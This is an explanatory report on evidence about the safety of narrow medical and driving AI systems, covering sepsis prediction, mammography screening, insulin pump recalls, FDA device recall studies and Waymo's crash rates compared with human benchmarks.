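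Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. Antibiotic orders were also among its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already acted.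 In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this input as a possible cause of the model's poor performance. When the Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The program calculated its weighted sum as written and had no other objective, so the result can be explained without a bug. A run-time monitor that checked the program against its specification would have flagged nothing. But the hospitals wanted an early warning, and the model often identified cases that their staff had already noticed.

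Weak performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

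Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 encounters. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When each model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the original. The typical correct warning came between 2 and 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

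Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

The 60% leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. (A model could hardly have given much warning for patients who were that ill on arrival.)

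The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection), and an alert could prompt staff to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model was introduced, which suggests this effect was small. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

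### The MASAI trial of mammography screening

The experiments on automation bias among radiologists included too many wrong AI answers to show whether such tools do more harm than good in ordinary screening. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

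In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read it only if the score was 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

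There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so it passed narrowly. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but screening with AI caught more of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

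*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. There could have been many more needless recalls if automation bias had led radiologists to accept the AI's false alarms.

MASAI is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can do its intended job when people work alongside it, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The confidence interval is consistent with up to 18% more interval cancers, or about 3 extra per 10,000 women. The higher detection rate held across age groups and breast densities, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

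The trial also tested only one version of one program, Transpara 1.7. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. These results are reassuring about the update, but they cover only the scores, so a clinic that installs version 2.1 has to assume that radiologists will respond to it as they did to the version in the trial.

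### An AI stethoscope that most surgeries stopped using

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a more disappointing trial result. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms check for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm and valve disease. The team randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive the stethoscope or carry on as usual.

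The trial found no benefit. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The simplest explanation is that doctors rarely used the device. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they examined at most 1.8% of patients. If the examined patients were typical, even doubling their rate of diagnosis would have raised the total by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect.

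The patients examined with the stethoscope were probably not typical, because the trial's published protocol let clinicians use it at their own discretion and they had good reason to pick people with symptoms. This also makes it harder to interpret the British Heart Foundation's more favourable figure, that people examined with the device were 2.33 times more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the link as independent of other factors, but statistical adjustment can't account for everything a doctor notices in the consulting room. The randomised comparison between practices avoids this problem.

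Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or heart scan. The algorithm may still have worked as designed. If a test catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people, and 10 in every 100 patients are ill, it will flag 8 ill patients and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so 69% of its alarms will be false. Designers can calculate this share in advance if they know how common the illness is among the people doctors will test.

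After 12 months, 70% of the surgeries with the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker attributes the decline at some practices to the extra steps the device added and its poor fit with their record systems. Externally validating the algorithms would not have revealed the decline, because researchers in such a study run the algorithm on every recording they have.

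### How an insulin controller sets and limits a dose

Automated insulin delivery comes closest to the bounded view of a narrow system. It has one number to control, a preset target and hard limits on what it can do. Where the Omnipod 5 works from a forecast of glucose, the MiniMed 670G, an earlier pump from Medtronic, uses a "proportional-integral-derivative algorithm with insulin feedback", according to *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*. In outline, such a controller calculates

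$$u=K_P\,e+K_I\!\int e\,dt+K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}-K_B\,B$$

where $u$ is the insulin rate, $e$ is how far glucose is above the target, $B$ is an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, and the $K$s are fixed weights. The first term responds to high glucose now, the integral to glucose that has stayed high, and the derivative to glucose that is rising. The last term reduces the dose to allow for insulin that has yet to take effect.

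The limits come next. If $u_{\max}$ is the cap, the pump delivers

$$u_{\text{given}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if glucose is low or soon will be}\\ \max(0,\min(u,u_{\max})) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a wearer's background rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour and the cap is four times that, the system reduces a request for 5.5 units an hour to 4. If it predicts low blood glucose, it reduces any request to zero. The newer MiniMed 780G can suspend insulin in this way, according to PlainRecalls. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to enter doses for meals.

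These limits can stop the pump from delivering more insulin, but they can't remove insulin already under the skin, and an insulin-only pump can't raise glucose. A wearer may therefore have dangerously low glucose even after the pump has stopped delivering insulin.

### Severe low blood sugar in trials

Several trials of automated insulin delivery recorded no severe lows, meaning episodes of low blood sugar in which the person needs someone else's help to recover. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* covers 36 people who used an Omnipod system for 14 days. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* describes a trial of 86 people, 46 of whom were randomly assigned to automated delivery. The main safety trial of the MiniMed 670G followed 124 people and had no control group. When a trial records no events, the rule of three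 gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate.

| Trial | People on the system | Duration | Severe lows | Upper bound per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod, first outpatient test | 36 | 14 days | 0 | 217 |
| Randomised closed-loop trial | 46 | 12 weeks | 0 | 28 |
| MiniMed 670G safety trial | 124 | 3 months | 0 | 10 |

The Omnipod result is compatible with two severe lows per person every year, which would be unsafe. The larger trials support much stronger claims, but none of the three could have detected a fault that harms one wearer in 1,000 a year. The evidence that automated delivery helps is stronger than the table alone suggests. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* reviews several studies in which hybrid systems reduced lows, including severe ones, particularly at night.

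Other trials recorded severe lows that happened while the automated system was off. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two adults who had severe lows an hour after their systems lost the wireless connection to the pump. The algorithm had predicted the lows and suspended insulin before the connection dropped. Exercise earlier in the day probably contributed to one low, and the other person had apparently delivered too much insulin by mistake while changing the infusion set. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, a trial with dialysis patients, one person had a severe low after the system had been off for at least 24 hours.

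Whether these three events belong in the residual rate depends on what the rate is for. An engineer assessing the algorithm's safety can reasonably count only the hours when it was running. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the system needs to count everyone who was given one, because lost connections and switched-off pumps are part of using it. The stethoscope trial took the doctor's approach, which is why it found no benefit from a device that may work well when it is used.

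Hardware also failed more often with automation in two small trials. The dialysis patients had five device deficiencies during automated delivery and one during standard treatment. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* reported six during automated delivery, four of them in pumps, and none during standard treatment. None of the six led to an adverse event. Some difference was to be expected, because an automated system has more parts that can fail than the treatment it replaces.

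### What went wrong after the pumps went on sale

One recall concerned Tandem's Control-IQ+ dosing software, which can automatically give an extra dose of insulin to correct high glucose. According to the recall record copied in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, certain versions paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor could give this dose unexpectedly and cause low glucose. A cap on dose size would not stop an ordinary-sized dose given at the wrong time. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* lists 122,958 affected units.

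According to ItsRecalled, software updates caused three defects in the MiniMed 780G insulin pump, with a risk of delivering too much insulin, too little or none. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) explains that pumps with version 6.60 or 6.61 could stop delivering insulin or respond wrongly to a blood glucose reading the wearer entered by hand. Installing version 6.62 could cause a critical pump error after the update appeared to succeed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairs can introduce new faults.

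The most harmful recall involved a guardrail. Tandem's Mobi pump stops delivering insulin if it detects a blockage, and delivery stays off until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. Some pumps detected blockages that did not exist. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). An earlier software fault also stopped Mobi pumps from delivering insulin. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports four serious injuries and more than 17,700 affected devices.

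Suspending an insulin pump protects the wearer against low blood glucose, but is safe only for a short time. Without insulin, glucose rises, and the wearer may end up in hospital. A guardrail against low glucose can therefore cause high glucose, and vice versa. The pump has no safe state to hold while waiting for help, unlike a car, which can often stop at the side of the road.

Insulet recalled certain Omnipod 5 pods in March 2026 because a tear could let insulin leak out. The software cannot detect the leak directly. When glucose stays high, it raises the dose until it reaches the maximum for automated delivery, then alerts the wearer to check their glucose. The algorithm and the cap both worked as designed, but they could not make up for the lost insulin. According to the FDA record, the amount of missing insulin is unknown and depends partly on whether and when the wearer recognises the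 problem.

Testers can also miss combinations of ordinary actions. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) covers an iPhone app that failed if the user held down an entry field to magnify it while tapping a single number on the keyboard.

Such reports are difficult to turn into rates. *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas* (Ferguson and Lin, 2024) analysed 101 reports to the FDA about four automated systems between 2016 and 2023. Broken pumps were the largest group, with 26 reports, while seven reports described overdosing and seven underdosing. However, a wrong dose may be harder for a wearer to recognise and report than a broken pump.

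Ferguson and Lin estimated event rates by assuming that only one event in 100 reaches the database and dividing by estimated sales. This gave 50 events per 100,000 units for Tandem's t:slim X2, 300 for the Omnipod 5 and 2,771 for the two Medtronic pumps. If one event in ten reaches the database, all three figures fall tenfold. The Tandem figure also comes from a single report. The later recall of the Mobi, a different Tandem pump, involved 1,248 serious injuries from one fault, so finding almost no reports in the database is poor evidence that a pump is safe.

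### Three of 1,357 devices tested on patient outcomes

Most medical AI has far less evidence behind it than insulin pumps or MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and for published results.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
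|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. A trial counted as patient-centred only if such an outcome was its main measure. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

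The regulatory route helps explain the shortage. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have little clinical evidence behind it, so a long chain of devices can reach patients without anyone testing whether patients benefit.

The count of three is probably somewhat too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after the FDA cleared a device. They also point out that a lack of public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA does some monitoring that it does not publish. But the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

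Because of this gap, outsiders have no good basis for saying whether the residual rate for the other 1,354 devices is high or low. An accuracy test can measure how often a program misreads a scan, but not how often the doctor catches the error or what happens to the patient when nobody does. Researchers would need all three to estimate harm per patient.

Accuracy tests of medical AI are often small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only six had a reported randomised trial, and fewer than half had a reported sample size. The median reported sample size was 300. A program that made no errors on 300 independent cases could still have a true error rate of 1%.

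## Recalls and adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

Companies have tested few AI devices in trials large enough to reveal rare harm, so regulators rely heavily on evidence of problems that emerge after sale. In the United States, the public evidence is mainly adverse-event reports and recalls, which show that AI devices go wrong in use but not how often.

### How reports and recalls arise

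Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report certain problems to the FDA. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Events involving user error can also be reportable. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the company has to act quickly to protect public health. Doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

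In a recall, a company corrects a product or removes it from the market, usually on its own initiative. The correction may be a software update, as in some of the insulin-pump recalls. The FDA grades each recall by how dangerous the fault is. The lowest grade, Class III, covers faults unlikely to cause any health problem, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* A count of recalls therefore includes both trivial and deadly faults.

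Recalls and adverse-event reports cannot give a residual rate because neither records how much the devices are used. For the same reason, *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices without AI, warns that MAUDE counts cannot show which of several products is riskier. Many problems also go unreported.

The reports are just as weak on cause. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Every report omitted the event's location, and 32% omitted its date. Two reports were coded as deaths. Both concerned a blood glucose meter, but neither written account indicated that the meter was involved. The same meter had 275 reports, but many described user mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip. A high count can also reflect conscientious reporting by the manufacturer. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports,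 but both described a potentially fatal fault in which emergency alerts failed to reach the people they were meant for.

### Recalls among 950 AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so the number of separate faults was smaller than 182.

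| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

So the most common cause was a wrong result, which could come from a learned algorithm, an ordinary programming error or a faulty sensor. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* instead sorts recalls by origin and attributes half of them to the design of the device or its software.

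About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are so new that any recall has to be an early one, while older types of device have had years to accumulate late recalls. But Lee and colleagues calculated the share of devices that remained free of recalls over time, using a method that accounts for newer devices having been followed for less time. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk seems to be highest soon after clearance, when a product is first used across a wide range of patients and users.

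Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some of these devices may have been tested without the company publishing the results. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of the recalls.

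Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6) and accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The study did not adjust for sales, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, some of which may have fixed unexpected behaviour that is missing from the count.

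### A second study and its wide intervals

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and 43 (4.8%) of them were recalled. They estimated hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that, at any given time after clearance, devices with a feature are recalled at twice the rate of otherwise similar devices without it. An interval around the ratio that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

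| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe but no matching MAUDE report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Safety notice in Europe and a MAUDE report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 |
| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

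Only the top two intervals exclude 1, and the second barely does. Ren and colleagues still call missing clinical information a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that a feature raised the recall rate. Their predictions for individual devices are even less certain. For a typical device with reported usage problems in Europe and no clinical study, they put the chance of a recall within a year at 48.8%, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%.

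The raw figures look much closer to Lee's. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the predicted one-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Hardware may partly explain why the gap narrowed. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so some of their validation effect could come from scanners and monitors with ordinary mechanical or electrical faults.

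However, the adjustment could also hide a real effect. Ren and colleagues included problems reported after sale among more than 30 variables in their model. If skipping a clinical study leads to more of these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, then holding the problems constant leaves part of the harm from skipping the study out of the estimate. There were only 43 recalls, too few to determine how much is left out.

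In both studies, recalls were uncommon, many came early (a median of 15 months after clearance in Ren's study), and devices with a reported clinical study had fewer of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies use the FDA's list of AI devices and so must cover mostly the same products. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls. The number of patients in a device's clinical trials influenced the program's predictions most, but this finding calls for the same caution because the program was trained on Lee's data.

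Lee and colleagues categorised the recalls themselves and found that the main problem was devices giving wrong results. Ren and colleagues emphasise problems with use, but their categories come from adverse-event reports and European safety notices about the recalled products. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a device may have a report of misuse and a recall for a broken part. Moreover, 22 of Ren's 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice, so Ren's categories don't cover them.

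### Algorithm errors, bad data and misuse

Researchers have to read the written accounts to find out what went wrong. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, filed between 2015 and 2021. The reviewers sorted the reports by where the problem began, and a few fell outside the main groups below.

| Where the problem began | Reports | Example |
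|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | A mammography machine stopped in the middle of a scan |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | Part of an image was missing |
| The algorithm gave a wrong result | 25 | A heart test missed a serious loss of blood flow |
| The user made an error in operating the device | 11 | A patient was in the wrong position for radiotherapy |
| The user departed from the device's instructions | 7 | A heart attack patient relied on a rhythm detector |

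On these figures, wrong results from the algorithm account for 9% of the 266 reports. But 184 of the reports involved a single model of mammography machine, and most of those described mechanical failures that had little to do with AI. Among the remaining reports, the algorithm's share could be as high as 30%.

Reports of errors in use were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of device faults (10 of 18, compared with 33 of 248). This may exaggerate the danger of misuse, since people rarely report their own harmless mistakes. Still, misuse can arise even when the algorithm is right. Five people had a heart attack while a home device showed that their heart rhythm was normal. The device could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and a heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack. One person delayed seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer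 had stated the limitation on the label and attributed the events to user error, but a designer could reasonably have expected someone with chest pain to find a normal reading reassuring.

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent analysis, in which a general-purpose language model read 1,841 reports and assigned the codes that describe each problem. In 119 cases, the model disagreed with the manufacturer on whether the event was a death, an injury or a malfunction. When human reviewers compared a sample of the disputed codes without knowing who had assigned them, they preferred the model's choice 88% of the time.

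The language model's codes also suggested different causes. For one ultrasound system, the manufacturer had often chosen the code for a poor-quality image, while the language model chose the code for a defective component because the written accounts described a broken probe. Someone counting the manufacturer's codes could mistake a hardware fault for a problem with the image software. The most common code in both sets was for an incorrect or imprecise result, but that code describes what the user saw, not whether the algorithm or its input was wrong.

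Li and colleagues also found that devices with clinical testing had their first report at 0.43 times the rate of other devices (interval 0.24 to 0.75). This supports the case for testing more clearly than Ren's recall figures do. Hardware changes were associated with more reports (2.54, 1.6 to 4.1), while the result for software or algorithm changes was inconclusive (1.52, 0.86 to 2.7). The team calls this analysis exploratory, partly because the language model agreed with human readers on only about 80% of the device features.

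Some of the most important failures of a learned system would never appear in any of these accounts. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease when only 30 of them have it. The program badly overestimates the group's risk, but no single patient's result proves the error, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Doctors also wouldn't normally file a report about software that is merely unhelpful. The British surgeries that stopped using their AI stethoscopes would not have appeared in a database of this kind.

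### The TruDi surgical navigation system

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a sharp rise in reports about a surgical device after its maker added AI. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. Until then the FDA had received eight reports about the device, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100.

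The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

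Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Such reports cannot prove more than that, but this does not show that the AI was harmless.

The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports}=N\times r\times q$$

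where $N$ is the number of operations, $r$ the number of problems per operation and $q$ the share of problems that someone reports. The total rose by a factor of at least 100 / 8 = 12.5. If surgeons performed four times as many operations with TruDi in the later period, and each problem was three times as likely to be reported, those two changes alone would multiply the reports by 12. The system itself would be almost exactly as safe as before. If neither had changed, problems per operation would have risen more than twelvefold. The published figures fit both possibilities.

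Serious injuries are harder to overlook than malfunctions, so shifts in reporting should affect them less, but there were only 11. If the risk per operation stayed the same and surgeons used TruDi equally often each year, with about three years before the change and four after it, the chance that at least 10 of the 11 injuries would fall in the later period is about 2%. If yearly use doubled after the change, the chance is about 15%, so growth in sales could plausibly explain the pattern.

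Sales records could help answer this, and comparison with hospitals that kept the old software would help more. If reports rose from 2 to 6 per 10,000 operations at hospitals that installed the AI version, that would suggest the AI added 4 reports per 10,000. But if reports also rose from 2 to 5 at similar hospitals that did not install it, the estimate would fall to 1, because whatever caused the other 3 also affected hospitals without the AI. Lawyers and news coverage could still encourage more reporting about the AI version, so researchers would do better to count injuries from hospital records.

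Even a higher injury rate with the new version would not prove that the learned component was at fault, since a software release may change other things. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks, but the typical injury report alleges that the system displayed an instrument in the wrong position. An investigator would have to establish whether the AI could affect the displayed position, then run the recorded data from an operation through the old and new software and compare both results with the instrument's true position. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every report include the software version, the state of the input, the output, the user's response and, where possible, the exposure. Those details would let investigators begin such a comparison.

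### Medtronic's heart monitors

Medtronic's LINQ monitors sit under the skin and record the heart's rhythm. The company uses AI to filter out false alerts, and says this has greatly reduced them while keeping the true ones. Reuters found at least 16 reports that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none of the reports mentioned an injury.

Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some. If the company is right, counting each report as an AI failure would give 16 failures instead of one. But Medtronic has a stake in the conclusion and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check it.

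The one confirmed miss was also a kind of error that Medtronic had foreseen. The company warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, which is the usual side effect of suppressing false alarms. How often this happens matters to patients, but reports don't show it reliably. Clinics can easily recognise the false alerts they receive, but a missed rhythm is reported only if someone discovers it by other means.

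### Changing an algorithm after clearance

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 finding that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Under American rules, a company generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Requiring a submission every time a model is retrained would slow improvement. The FDA therefore allows a "predetermined change control plan", and it issued final guidance on these plans in 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how it will deal with the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release updates that stay within it without a new submission.

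A plan for a program that reads chest X-rays might, for example, allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still finds 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The plan would not allow the company to start offering the program for children, so the device's purpose would stay fixed while its weights changed. The plan's weakness is that the test set may be too small to reveal a rare error introduced by retraining.

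Monitoring after sale is needed to catch problems that testing misses. In the United States, the binding rules for this are still those for reporting deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Babic and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of accuracy caused by a change in the patients is not an adverse event, so the reporting system has no category for it. They propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. In 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Sebin and Karaman Sebin still listed it as a draft in September 2026, and even final FDA guidance does not bind companies.

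The FDA also has fewer people to examine these changes. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

European medical device law makes the software provider responsible for monitoring after sale and requires manufacturers to publish safety notices when they correct a fault. It has no specific requirements for AI, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. Providers depend on clinics to notice and report problems. In a survey by the society, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and their surveillance.

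## Crash rates of driverless taxis compared with human drivers

A federal order requires driverless taxi operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. This makes driverless taxis easier to assess than the TruDi system, whose injury rate outsiders cannot calculate because nobody has published how many operations surgeons perform with it. Waymo's record is the strongest statistical evidence that a narrow system can work in public with little harm.

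### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's data to the end of June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77. Over the whole distance, that makes

$$0.67\times271.3\approx182\qquad\text{and}\qquad3.77\times271.3\approx1{,}023$$

so Waymo had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The difference is the 841 crashes, or 82%, that Waymo announced on 24 September 2026. The count includes anyone hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

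Waymo's taxis had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time, so the count could still rise. The company gives no separate figure for deaths because its taxis have not driven far enough for a difference to be detectable.

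In June, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the same 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March. The injury rate therefore did not rise dramatically over the next 51 million miles, but a running total changes slowly. If the rate had doubled between April and June, the overall reduction would have fallen only to 79%. Waymo combines data from different software releases because smaller samples give less certain results, so the figures describe the fleet's past performance better than that of its current software.

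### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

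In outline, the benchmark for injury crashes is

$$b=\frac{1}{1-0.32}\sum_a w_a\,\frac{V_a}{M_a}$$

where $V_a$ is the number of human-driven passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in area $a$, $M_a$ is the distance people drove there, and $w_a$ is the share of Waymo's own miles in that area. The weights matter because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and Waymo does much of its driving in dense districts.

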